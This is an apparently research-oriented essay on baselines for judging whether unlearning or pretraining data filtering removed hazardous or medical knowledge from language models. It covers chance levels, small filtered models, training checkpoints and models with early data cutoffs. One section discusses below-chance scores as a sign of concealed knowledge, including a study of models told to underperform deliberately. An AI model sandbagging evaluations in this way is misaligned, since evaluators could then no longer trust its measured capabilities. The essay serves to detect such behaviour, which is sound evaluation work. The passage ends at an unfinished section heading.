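Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 points. They reported this as a 33% reduction because they first subtracted the chance score of 25% from both accuracies. The filtered model kept (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25), or 67%, of the margin above chance.

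That 67% could come from knowledge the filter missed, or from correct answers that don't require knowledge of the topic. If a perfectly filtered model would score 30% on these questions, the 2.9-point drop is 78% of the largest drop filtering could have achieved. The published percentage fairly describes the change in score, but it doesn't measure how complete the filtering was.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses both kinds of target. On TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, the target is the score of a model retrained without the material to forget, which allows for facts that such a model could guess. The target is chance on WMDP (25%) and on the paper's own test about the occupations of invented people, which has eight possible answers (12.5%). Chance is a more reasonable target for the invented people than for WMDP, provided that nothing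 else about a person hints at the job.

On the cybersecurity questions, their method lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model from 53.0% to 27.6%, which they write is nearly at the target. For a model that starts at 53.0%, the correction for harmless questions gives an expected score of 29.4%, so their model may already have fallen below the ignorance level. This is uncertain because the correction comes from a small sample of questions, but there is no good reason to lower accuracy the remaining 2.6 points to chance.

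A relearning measure can also use chance as a floor for the starting score. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) split the WMDP questions into groups and unlearned them in stages, then retrained the model on some groups and tested it on the others. Their recovery rate is the accuracy a layered model regains divided by the accuracy a model regains after the ordinary version of the same method. They count any starting score below chance (25%) as 25%, which they say keeps the rate from being inflated when a model is already at the theoretical minimum.

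The rule can make a big difference. In one comparison, the layered version of RMU rose from 15% to 26% and ordinary RMU from 27% to 43%. These are raw gains of 11 and 16 points, which give a recovery rate of 0.69. If only gains above the 25% floor count, the layered model's gain shrinks to one point and the recovery rate to 0.06. If the ignorance level on these questions were 35%, the layered model would not have recovered any usable knowledge, and only eight points of the ordinary model's gain would count.

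Qian and colleagues also treat a group of questions as forgotten if the model scores below 35%, a threshold they chose on purely statistical grounds. Their smallest groups have about 184 questions, so the standard deviation of a guesser's score is 3.2 points, and three standard deviations above 25% is just under 35%. On all 735 of their questions, the same rule would give a threshold of about 30%. A model that never learned the topic but could use shortcuts might therefore pass as ignorant on a small group and fail on the full set, only because the longer test is better at distinguishing it from a guesser.

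### Scores significantly below chance

A guesser sometimes scores below 25% by bad luck. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a guesser gets r or fewer of n four-choice questions right:

P(X ≤ r) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The layered model's 15% was on a third of the 735 questions, so it got about 37 of 245 right. A guesser would average 61, and would get 37 or fewer less than once in 8,000 attempts. The 15% is one of the two lowest among 66 such scores in the paper, but even 66 guessers would have less than a 1% chance of producing one that low.

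Psychologists have long used this reasoning to detect people who feign memory loss or a sensory deficit. In a forced-choice test, the examinee has to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer every time. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains that people with a genuine impairment score around chance, while people who feign one tend to score below it because they know the right answers and avoid them.

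*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability. When asked repeatedly which of two sets of coins was worth more, he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. The probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

A score below chance suggests concealed knowledge, but a score at chance does not rule it out. Orthey and colleagues note that a substantial proportion of people who feign an impairment deliberately answer at random, and the test misses them. A score below the lower limit of guessing can also result from systematic technical or procedural errors, which *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, lists alongside feigning as explanations.

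Both cautions apply to language models. A model that always answers "A" scores the share of questions whose correct answer is "A", which may be below 25%. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform favored certain answer positions and did not avoid the correct answers. The 15% score is therefore good evidence that the model was not guessing uniformly. To show that it was avoiding the right answers, one would have to check which letters it chose and rerun the test with the options shuffled.

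Clinicians also judge scores against how genuinely impaired people perform, not just against chance. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a memory test with 50 two-choice items. Scores significantly below 50%, in practice 18 or fewer correct, suggest feigning. But the test is much easier than it looks, even for people with real impairments, so clinicians should already suspect feigning at 45 or fewer correct on the second trial.

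The equivalent for WMDP-Bio is to compare the candidate with a filtered model. A candidate that scores 25% on the full multiple-choice test matches random guessing, but it is about 15 points below the strongly filtered model. Since both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can count the questions that only one of them gets right. If the two were equally good at the test, each would get about half of these questions right. The binomial formula, with 0.5 in place of both 0.25 and 0.75, gives the probability under that assumption of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

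## Can a small filtered model stand in for a large one?

Training a filtered model at full size takes as much computation as training the original, but a small one takes far less. Researchers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model with 113 million parameters therefore needs about 1/3,700 of the computation of one with 6.9 billion. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models of the smaller size on a single graphics processor.

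A developer might therefore train a small model without virology, give it the virology test and use its score as the ignorance level for a much larger candidate. That level would be too low. Even if neither model had read any virology, the large one would understand the questions better, work out more from general biology and probably be better at spotting an option that looks out of place.

Measuring loss instead of test scores doesn't solve the problem. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the filtered models' loss on medical text fell as the models grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered models' did. The loss that indicates ignorance of medicine therefore depends on the model's size.

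Larger models may also learn more from whatever the filter misses. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted the same texts in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, the larger model memorised more of the texts, and fewer copies were enough to measure its memorisation.

### Running the whole comparison at small size

A better use of small models is to repeat the entire experiment with them. At each size, the developer trains an unfiltered model and a filtered one that match in everything but the topic. Further training on filtered text then turns a copy of the unfiltered model into a small candidate, and the filtered model gets the same further training. If Lᵤ, L_f and L_c are the losses of the unfiltered model, the filtered model and the candidate on held-out text about the topic, the formula for the remaining share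 has the same form as for accuracy:

remaining share = (L_f − L_c) / (L_f − Lᵤ).

The share is 0 when the candidate matches the filtered model and 1 when it matches the unfiltered one. Suppose the losses at 113 million parameters are 3.2 for the unfiltered model, 3.8 for the filtered one and 3.5 for the candidate, which gives a share of 0.5. At 521 million parameters, the losses are 2.8, 3.5 and 3.0, which gives a share of 0.71. If the trend continues, the developer should expect a full-size candidate's share to be higher than 0.71.

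The larger candidate's loss is 0.8 nats below that of the small filtered model, but only 0.5 below that of the filtered model of its own size. The other 0.3 nats come from the candidate's larger size.

Pretraining both versions at 113, 224 and 521 million parameters, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 1.4% of the computation of one 6.9-billion-parameter run. There is some precedent for extrapolating from runs like these. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fitted loss formulas to small models trained on different data mixtures, and the formulas predicted the losses of larger models well. A filtered corpus is also a data mixture, with one domain's share close to zero.

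Accuracy would be a poor measure for this experiment, because small models often score near chance whether or not their training data covered the topic. Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice medical exams on their smaller models and found even the unfiltered ones too weak to show whether filtering had worked. They also had to train their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice format. Accuracy on held-out general questions rose from 23% to 66% after training on 122,000 examples.

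If the unfiltered and filtered models both score 25%, there is no gap to extrapolate, and a developer could easily conclude that neither model knows any medicine. Glarou and Jaggi avoid this problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer to a medical question. That probability can rise long before the correct answer becomes the model's first choice.

### Turning a loss into training compute

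Losses are hard to compare across model sizes because a weak model can reduce its loss by a tenth of a nat more easily than a strong one can. Rathi and Radford therefore converted each loss into an amount of computation. They trained models of six sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose medicine as the target topic because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their definition of medicine included virology and human physiology but not public health, psychiatry or general biology.

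They measured loss on research articles from PubMed, a medical database, after removing non-medical documents and unrelated words. To check for wider damage, they also measured loss on biology papers and on papers from other fields.

The conversion starts with the unfiltered models. Plotting their loss on medical text against their training computation, with both axes logarithmic, gives a nearly straight line. Suppose three unfiltered models have these values:

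| Training computation | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.00 |
| 10 units | 3.20 |
| 100 units | 2.56 |

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 0.8. Now suppose a filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.5. An unfiltered model would reach that loss somewhere between 1 and 10 units, and a straight line between the two points on the logarithmic plot gives the amount E:

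log₁₀ E = ln(4.00 / 3.50) / ln(4.00 / 3.20) ≈ 0.60, so E ≈ 4 units.

The filtered model has the same loss on medicine as a model given 4 units of ordinary training, so its equivalent training compute is 4 units. Its own training took 100 units, so filtering slowed its learning of medicine by a factor of 25. If a candidate made from the 100-unit unfiltered model had a loss of 2.8 on medicine, its equivalent training compute would be about 40 units. That figure would have to fall to 4 for the candidate to match a model that never learned medicine.

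This unit works better than accuracy for comparing models of different sizes. It compares each filtered model with unfiltered models from the same series, so general improvements from scale largely cancel out. It also has no floor like chance accuracy, where differences between models disappear. But it reflects general language ability as well as medical knowledge. A large filtered model can match the loss of a small unfiltered one because it is better at ordinary English, even though the small model has learned more medicine. A filtered model's equivalent compute is therefore above zero even if nothing leaked through the filter.

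For their largest models, Rathi and Radford reported slowdowns of this kind by factors of about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token filtering. The larger figure is for a version that replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Their alternative, loss masking, leaves those tokens visible as context but does not train the model to predict them.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the line past the smallest unfiltered model. That model has 61 million parameters and, if the number of tokens rises in step with the number of parameters, used about 1/890 of the computation of the largest, so an equivalent of 1/7,000 is below the measured range. The measurements more directly support the weaker claim that the token-filtered model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with a thirtieth of its parameters.

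Loss can also be high for the trivial reason that a model gives almost no probability in any context to words it has never had to produce. A slight adjustment to those probabilities could remove much of the loss. In their Spanish experiments, Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a simple correction to each model's output scores before measuring loss. Someone using equivalent compute to judge a candidate should apply the same correction to the candidate and all the reference models, or the filtered models might look more ignorant than they are.

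### How the gap changes with size

The slowdown from filtering grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments, so a factor measured on a small model can't be applied directly to a large one. If both series follow power laws, however, the growth is predictable. Write C for training computation, aC^(−α) for the loss of the unfiltered models and bC^(−β) for that of the filtered ones. Setting the unfiltered loss at E equal to the filtered loss at C and solving for the slowdown gives

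C / E = (b / a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α).

If β equals α, the slowdown is the same at every size. Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller than α. If β were three quarters of α, the slowdown would grow as the fourth root of computation, so it would be almost eight times as large at 6.9 billion parameters as at 113 million.

Some of this growth occurs because the unfiltered models keep getting better at medicine. Larger filtered models don't necessarily know less medicine than smaller ones, and their falling loss suggests that they don't.

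Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to make medicine harder to relearn, but they also trained matched unfiltered and filtered models at four of the sizes Rathi and Radford used. The table shows how much filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions.

| Parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 |
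| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 |

With document filtering, the gap in loss on medical text has no clear trend. This can be consistent with a growing slowdown, because the same gap in loss can correspond to a larger slowdown when models are trained with more compute. In the worked example, a gap of 0.64 nats makes a filtered model trained with 10 units of compute equivalent to an unfiltered model trained with 1.5 units, a slowdown of 6.6. At 100 units, the same gap gives a slowdown of 10. The two studies used different filters and different medical texts, so their results need not agree exactly.

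The rise under token filtering is harder to interpret. Glarou and Jaggi removed 15% of tokens at the three smaller sizes and 20% at the largest, so the jump from 2.61 to 3.04 is partly due to a stricter filter. They also pretrained each model only once, so differences of about a tenth between sizes could be chance. Keeping the filter fixed and training several copies at the smaller sizes, where repetition takes little compute, would make extrapolation more reliable.

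The biology column shows that the document-filtered models were weaker than the unfiltered ones in this neighbouring subject at every size. On general web text they did slightly better, by 0.02 to 0.03 nats, so a test of general ability alone would have missed the weaker performance in biology.

### Small models that see the topic only early in training

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when they began masking medical tokens. This is close to training a finished model further on filtered text, which neither study did. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective, measured in equivalent compute, than filtering from the start. For the remaining 60% of the run, the models no longer learned to predict medical text, but this did not make up for the early exposure.

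This is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove a topic with a short period of further training. The evidence is indirect, because the models still saw medical words as context and were only partway through training when the masking began. Their learning rate was also still fairly high, and higher learning rates sped up forgetting in Luo and colleagues' French and English experiment. A finished model trained further at a low rate might forget even less.

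*Hubble* offers a similar comparison for individual texts. Its core set has eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard version is an ordinary web corpus from which Wei and colleagues removed documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. The other version adds book passages, biographies and exam questions, some up to 256 times. The additions make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not lower the models' general scores, so each standard model is a well-matched reference for its counterpart trained with the added texts.

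In further runs at 1 billion parameters, the researchers added the texts only during certain parts of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout.

The contrast with medicine probably arises because ordinary web text doesn't require a model to remember the exact wording of a planted passage, whereas biology and everyday writing about health keep some medical knowledge in use. Planted passages may therefore be a poor substitute for virology in a developer's study. Wei and colleagues also describe their measurements as lower bounds on what a model has memorised, so the apparent forgetting could partly be suppression.

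The choice of measure affects the result here too. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss than its reference on Wikipedia passages inserted four times, but a test of whether it could reproduce the passages word for word showed a difference only at 16 copies.

### Where the extrapolation could break

The trend might reverse at sizes no one has tested. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, so filtering would become less effective as models grow. The larger *Hubble* models memorised more, which makes this more plausible. Extrapolating from small models would then set the ignorance level too low, and a full-size candidate could appear to have kept knowledge that a filtered model of its size would also have.

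The curves might also bend without reversing. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that each dataset has its own slope and floor, a loss that scaling cannot get below. If the filtered models approach a higher floor on medical text than the unfiltered ones, their equivalent compute will stop growing while their actual compute continues to rise. The slowdown would then increase faster than the power law predicts. The paper also cautions that loss does not always predict task performance.

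Before relying on the extrapolation, a developer can test it by fitting the trend to all the small models except the largest and predicting the largest one's result. This test isn't possible with only two sizes, as in *Hubble*, because a straight line fits any two points. The candidate's remaining share needs the same check as the filtered model's slowdown, because a reliable estimate of ignorance at full size doesn't show how quickly a large model forgets.

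## Do checkpoints from early in training show ignorance or immaturity?

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and some publish them. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, with tools that show which text a model had seen by any step. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes checkpoints for its OLMo models. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), one OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters has 267.

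An evaluator could run a virology test on every checkpoint, find the last one that scores at chance and use it as the reference model. This requires no further training. The checkpoint has the same architecture as the finished model and learned from the same text in the same order, up to the step where the developer saved it.

An early checkpoint is worse at everything than the finished model. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for OLMo 2 checkpoints on a test of how-to instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.09 after 1% of pretraining, 7.10 after 20%, 8.39 after 60% and 10.43 at the end. A model that scores 0.09 on this test will probably fail a virology test too, however much virology it was trained on. Using it as a baseline would set the ignorance level too low, as using a small filtered model would.

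The checkpoint can also err in the opposite direction, because it may know more virology than its score suggests.

### What a model learns before its score rises

As with small models, accuracy can hide early progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question. Its loss on the correct answers falls from 4.6 nats to 0.8, while its accuracy can stay at zero if one wrong answer remains slightly more probable.

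Models seem to learn facts gradually. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to a model's pretraining text and tracked the probabilities the model gave them. Knowledge of the facts accumulated through many small updates, which faded unless the fact appeared again.

Models can also start learning facts very early in training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) identified test questions that a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to answer and still answered correctly at step 10,000. The model already answered at least 80% of them correctly by step 4,000, about 0.2% of the way through its pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that OLMo's recall of facts in English levelled off early, and that the model was more likely to know facts that appeared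 often. Details of virology appear less often than the names of capital cities, so models probably learn them later.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested how much a model's knowledge depends on its most recent training text. They chose facts that a model got wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next. Then they replaced every document used between the two checkpoints that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", and repeated the training from the earlier checkpoint. Accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

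One explanation is that earlier text had already brought the model close to knowing these facts, although it still answered wrongly. The researchers mention other explanations, such as chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model did not learn the facts at all, so whatever the earlier checkpoint held was not enough by itself.

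The test format also matters. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts. The models could often tell whether a stated fact was true while they still almost never produced it when asked a question. A checkpoint that fails every open question on virology might therefore still recognise many of the answers.

This may help explain an older result. Biderman and colleagues found that in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on trivia depended on how often the relevant names appeared in the training text, but only after the first 45% of training. Their test required the model to produce the exact answer, so the result doesn't show that a checkpoint from the first 45% has learned few facts.

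But sudden improvements are sometimes real. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that abilities seem to emerge abruptly because researchers measure them with all-or-nothing scores. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tested this for grammar by comparing the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect sentences. For most rules, the difference grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did, so there was no long build-up that accuracy failed to show. An evaluator has to check whether the log-probabilities for the target topic start improving well before accuracy does.

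### Choosing the checkpoint by loss

The obvious fix is to choose the checkpoint by its loss on topic text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) use a measure of this kind for models that still score at chance. They divide the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer by the answer's length in bytes, which gives bits per byte when the NLL is in bits. An evaluator could compute this for the answers to virology questions at each checkpoint and look for the point where it starts to fall faster than the model's general improvement would explain.

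Loss on general text is no substitute, because in the grammar study it fell smoothly while different rules improved at different times. The evaluator should also average several neighbouring checkpoints, because *LMEnt* (2025) tracks facts that a model learns in one stretch of training and forgets in another. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that behaviour on some tests swings back and forth between checkpoints, even when measured by probabilities, although scores on ten common datasets were stable.

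The trouble is that loss on virology text starts falling almost immediately, since learning any English makes it more predictable. Choosing an earlier checkpoint to avoid virology knowledge therefore makes the reference less mature. Control topics, which should be about as hard as virology and about as common in the training data, help show how much of the loss is due to immaturity. Suppose the losses, in nats per token, are:

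| Model | Virology | Botany |
|---|---|---|
| Finished unfiltered model | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Early checkpoint | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Candidate | 3.1 | 2.5 |

This checkpoint can't show how a mature model without virology would perform. Its loss is 0.9 nats higher than the finished model's on both subjects, so its deficit isn't specific to virology. Subtracting the 0.9 leaves a virology loss of 2.6, the same as that of the model that read all the virology. If the developer looked only at virology, they would conclude without good evidence that the candidate still knows more than an ignorant model.

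*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses a similar comparison to measure memorisation in Pythia, contrasting text a model has trained on with text it has not, across the same checkpoints. The comparison can reveal a bad reference, but it can't fix one that has learned the target and control topics equally well.

Some kinds of learning may not show up in the loss either. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned how common each answer was, which is enough to reach a certain loss without knowing anything about individuals. If 200 birthplaces are equally common, that loss is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The models then stayed at this loss for a long time before learning who was born where.

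During this plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns (the way a network selects which earlier words to use) needed to look up facts about a person. A new model learned faster when the researchers imposed attention patterns from later in the plateau on it, and patterns from after the plateau removed the delay completely.

During the plateau, the model develops a general way of retrieving facts, which probably shouldn't count as knowledge of the topic. A mature filtered model would presumably have acquired it from other subjects. A checkpoint saved before it forms would learn virology too slowly to be a good standard for a relearning test.

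### Branching from a checkpoint

A developer can also remove the immaturity by finishing the checkpoint's training on filtered text. The developer loads the saved weights and the optimizer state (the training algorithm's running averages of past updates), then resumes training with the original learning-rate schedule. The remaining documents stay in the same order, but harmless text replaces anything on virology.

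Biderman and colleagues did something similar to study gender bias. They repeated the last 7% of training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. This reduced stereotyped answers at all four model sizes they tried, with little effect on general language ability. A fairly short branch can therefore change a model's behaviour, but changing a tendency is easier than removing a body of facts.

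If a full training run uses compute C and a branch starts after a fraction f of the run, the branch uses (1 − f)C. Branching at 20% therefore saves a fifth of the compute, and branching at 60% saves three fifths. The savings are slightly smaller when later training stages must also be repeated.

Ettinger and colleagues give run times for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and a price of $2 per processor-hour. From these, pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 977,000 processor-hours, and two shorter stages after it took about 61,000. The costs of a reference model would be roughly:

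| Start of filtering | Tokens already seen | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | $2.08 million | None |
| 20% of pretraining | 1.1 trillion | $1.69 million | 19% |
| 60% of pretraining | 3.3 trillion | $0.90 million | 56% |
| End of pretraining | 5.5 trillion | $0.12 million | 94% |

These compute figures are for a single branch. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work over many processors. They ran each condition three to five times. Two branches started 20% of the way through training would together take more compute than one complete run from scratch.

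### What the model learned before the branch

If virology made up 0.1% of the text and were spread evenly, the model would have read 1.1 billion tokens of it before a branch at 20% of training and 3.3 billion before one at 60%. The reference would then have been trained first on the topic and later on text without it. The developer made the candidate the same way, but started its filtered training later. As with references fine-tuned from a pretrained checkpoint, a match could mean that both models still have the knowledge.

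The most direct evidence that this matters is that Rathi and Radford's filtering worked much less well when it started late. More encouragingly, the early passages that Wei and colleagues planted did fade. But Biderman and colleagues found that the passages their models had memorised came about equally from all parts of training. Some of those passages may have had later copies or near-copies, which filtering would remove from a branch.

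A branched reference might also differ from a filtered model even when their losses match. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed varying amounts of text about music into the pretraining of small models, then trained each model on music until it stopped improving. The models reached almost the same loss, but after further training on chemistry, those pretrained on more music text retained more of what they had learned about music.

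Davidson and colleagues also found that when they trained their models further on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the earlier facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The loss on the original sentences tracked the ability to produce the facts and was a poor guide to the ability to recognise them.

Earlier exposure would probably make the reference learn too quickly in a relearning test. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that models learn new facts more easily when the facts relate to something they already know. If the branched reference relearns virology quickly because it has kept some of what it learned, a candidate with suppressed knowledge may appear to learn at a normal pace.

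These errors all favour the candidate, so a branched reference is more useful for showing that removal has failed than that it has succeeded. A candidate that clearly knows more virology than the branched model probably knows more than a truly ignorant one. A developer who has the compute for two branches could compare one taken 20% of the way through training with one taken at 60%. If the earlier branch knows less virology, the later one is not ignorant, and the earlier one may not be either.

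### Topics that enter training late

An early checkpoint is a sound starting point when the topic first appears in the training data at a known later stage. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then, in midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and finally on long documents. They published the data for every stage, so an evaluator can search it for the topic. If the topic appears only in midtraining, the last checkpoint before that stage was not trained on it.

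The developer should still put this checkpoint through the later stages with the topic removed. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score on how-to instructions rose from 1.59 to 6.39 during midtraining. A reference that skipped midtraining would also lack everything else the model learned there. Yang and Yeung's starting model had a similar problem, because it had none of the facts they wanted to keep. In the Olmo 3 example, repeating the later stages costs about $123,000.

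Virology doesn't meet the condition, because Olmo 3's pretraining text includes web pages and academic papers. A set of invented facts or a collection of private manuals added late in training could meet it. A topic that appears in the midtraining data doesn't necessarily meet it, because that data also reuses high-quality text from pretraining.

Developers can plan for this by holding a topic back until later in training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) did something similar in some of its runs, using only safe text for the first 20% of 600 billion tokens before introducing other material. A checkpoint from the end of such a period would be a clean place to branch. However, Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training, so that the model is more likely to forget it. Holding virology back would make a good reference easier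 to produce, but it could also make the virology harder to remove.

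## What do models whose training data ends before the topic existed show?

Training text that ends in 2018 contains nothing about COVID-19, not even a passing mention in an article about something else, because the disease appeared at the end of 2019. A developer who wants a reference model for that topic can therefore select documents by date alone, without a blocklist or classifier.

This baseline works only for topics that began at an identifiable time, such as an event, an invention or a new disease. Virology as a whole goes back to the 1890s, and a model trained only on earlier text would be a poor match for any modern candidate. Even when a topic is new, a model can infer some facts about it from older material. Researchers had studied coronaviruses for decades before 2019, so a model trained only on text from before then could correctly answer some questions about the new one.

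Many of these models come from finance. When economists test whether a language model can predict share prices from old news, the model has an unfair advantage if it was trained on text about what happened next. They call this lookahead bias. To avoid it, He, Lv and colleagues built ChronoGPT, described in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), a family of small models with one checkpoint for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens.

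### Questions that give only a date

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, used both families to measure how much modern models remember about the US economy. They gave the model only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of GDP growth for that quarter was above or below 2% a year. The model's score for the quarter was its log-probability of "above" minus that of "below".

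They summarised the 100 scores as an AUC (area under the curve). If every quarter of strong growth is paired with every quarter of weak growth, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the strong quarter has the higher score. Suppose three strong quarters score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and two weak ones score 0.3 and −0.2. The strong quarter has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A general preference for "above" doesn't change the AUC, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged.

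For a baseline, the researchers sent each question to the ChronoGPT checkpoint whose training data ended the year before, so it could not know the answer. These checkpoints scored 0.48, close to chance. A single checkpoint with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 on all the questions, and the paper's summary gives this as the level that models can reach without knowing the outcome. That figure is slightly too high, because the results for 47 of the 100 quarters were public before the cutoff. On the quarters from 2012 to 2024 alone, the same checkpoint scored 0.60.

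The paper also gives results for only those quarters whose first estimate came out after each checkpoint's cutoff:

| Checkpoint | Quarters it could not know | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2011 | 53 | 0.59 | 0.44 to 0.73 |
| ChronoGPT, 2015 | 37 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| ChronoGPT, 2019 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| DatedGPT, 2016 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| DatedGPT, 2020 | 17 | 0.33 | 0.00 to 0.70 |

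Models whose training data ended before the outcomes scored between 0.33 and 0.70. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that chance is the wrong baseline. It was also the wrong baseline for the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but those questions had badly written options to exploit, and this test had none. They attribute the higher scores to prior associations with dates and eras. If a model favours "above" for the years of a long expansion, it will rank many quarters correctly without having memorised any of them.

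The wording of the question can have a similar effect. When the researchers compared only quarters within the same year, the ChronoGPT checkpoints for 2015, 2019 and 2024 scored between 0.70 and 0.73, which looks like detailed memory. The scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.61 when they subtracted each model's average answer for the words "first", "second", "third" and "fourth". The models were apparently more inclined to answer "above" for some quarter numbers than for others, and this happened to fit the data.

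A second set of questions gave the date of a change in the Federal Reserve's interest rate and asked whether the rate went up or down. DatedGPT, again using only checkpoints from before each decision, scored 0.79 on the 31 decisions it could be tested on. Repeating the direction of the last change before the year of the decision scored only 0.54, so that strategy doesn't explain the model's score. Arunkumar and colleagues don't know what does, and they draw no conclusion from these questions. Mistral-7B, a modern model, scored 0.77 on the full set of 74 decisions, which would look like good evidence of memory against a baseline of 0.5.

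On GDP, the seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them beat the ChronoGPT baseline after correction for multiple comparisons. The modern models therefore seem to have retained some information about GDP. Mistral-7B scored 0.77 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. If further training on text without economic news lowered that score to 0.65, the model would keep 56% of its margin over chance, but only 29% of its margin over the 2011 checkpoint, which scored 0.60.

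Neither percentage is reliable, because the interval for the 2011 checkpoint includes 0.65. On this evidence the candidate could be fully ignorant.

The researchers hoped for a cleaner answer from comparing checkpoints with different cutoffs within each family. If a model has memorised outcomes, a checkpoint should do better on quarters before its cutoff than on later ones. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and all five intervals included zero. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints on the same questions was also inconclusive. On the sixteen results that came out between the 2011 and 2015 cutoffs, the earlier checkpoint had an AUC of 0.47 and the later one 0.62, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.20 to +0.41. The later checkpoint did worse in three of the five such comparisons.

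The ladder therefore doesn't show whether these small models retain any GDP figures. If a checkpoint trained on a topic scores the same as one that wasn't, a candidate's matching the second is weak evidence that the topic was removed. Before using one of these models as a baseline, an evaluator should confirm that the test distinguishes the two checkpoints.

Arunkumar and colleagues also point out that their questions cover only two outcomes in one country, and that the pre-cutoff models are small. Comparing them with modern models therefore mixes the effect of the cutoff with those of size and amount of training. When they instead used the 2024 ChronoGPT checkpoint, whose training data could have included the outcomes, the modern models were still ahead by 0.02 to 0.19, though none of these leads was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the modern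 models' advantage over the pre-cutoff baseline may therefore come from their larger size or better training.

### A model from 1913

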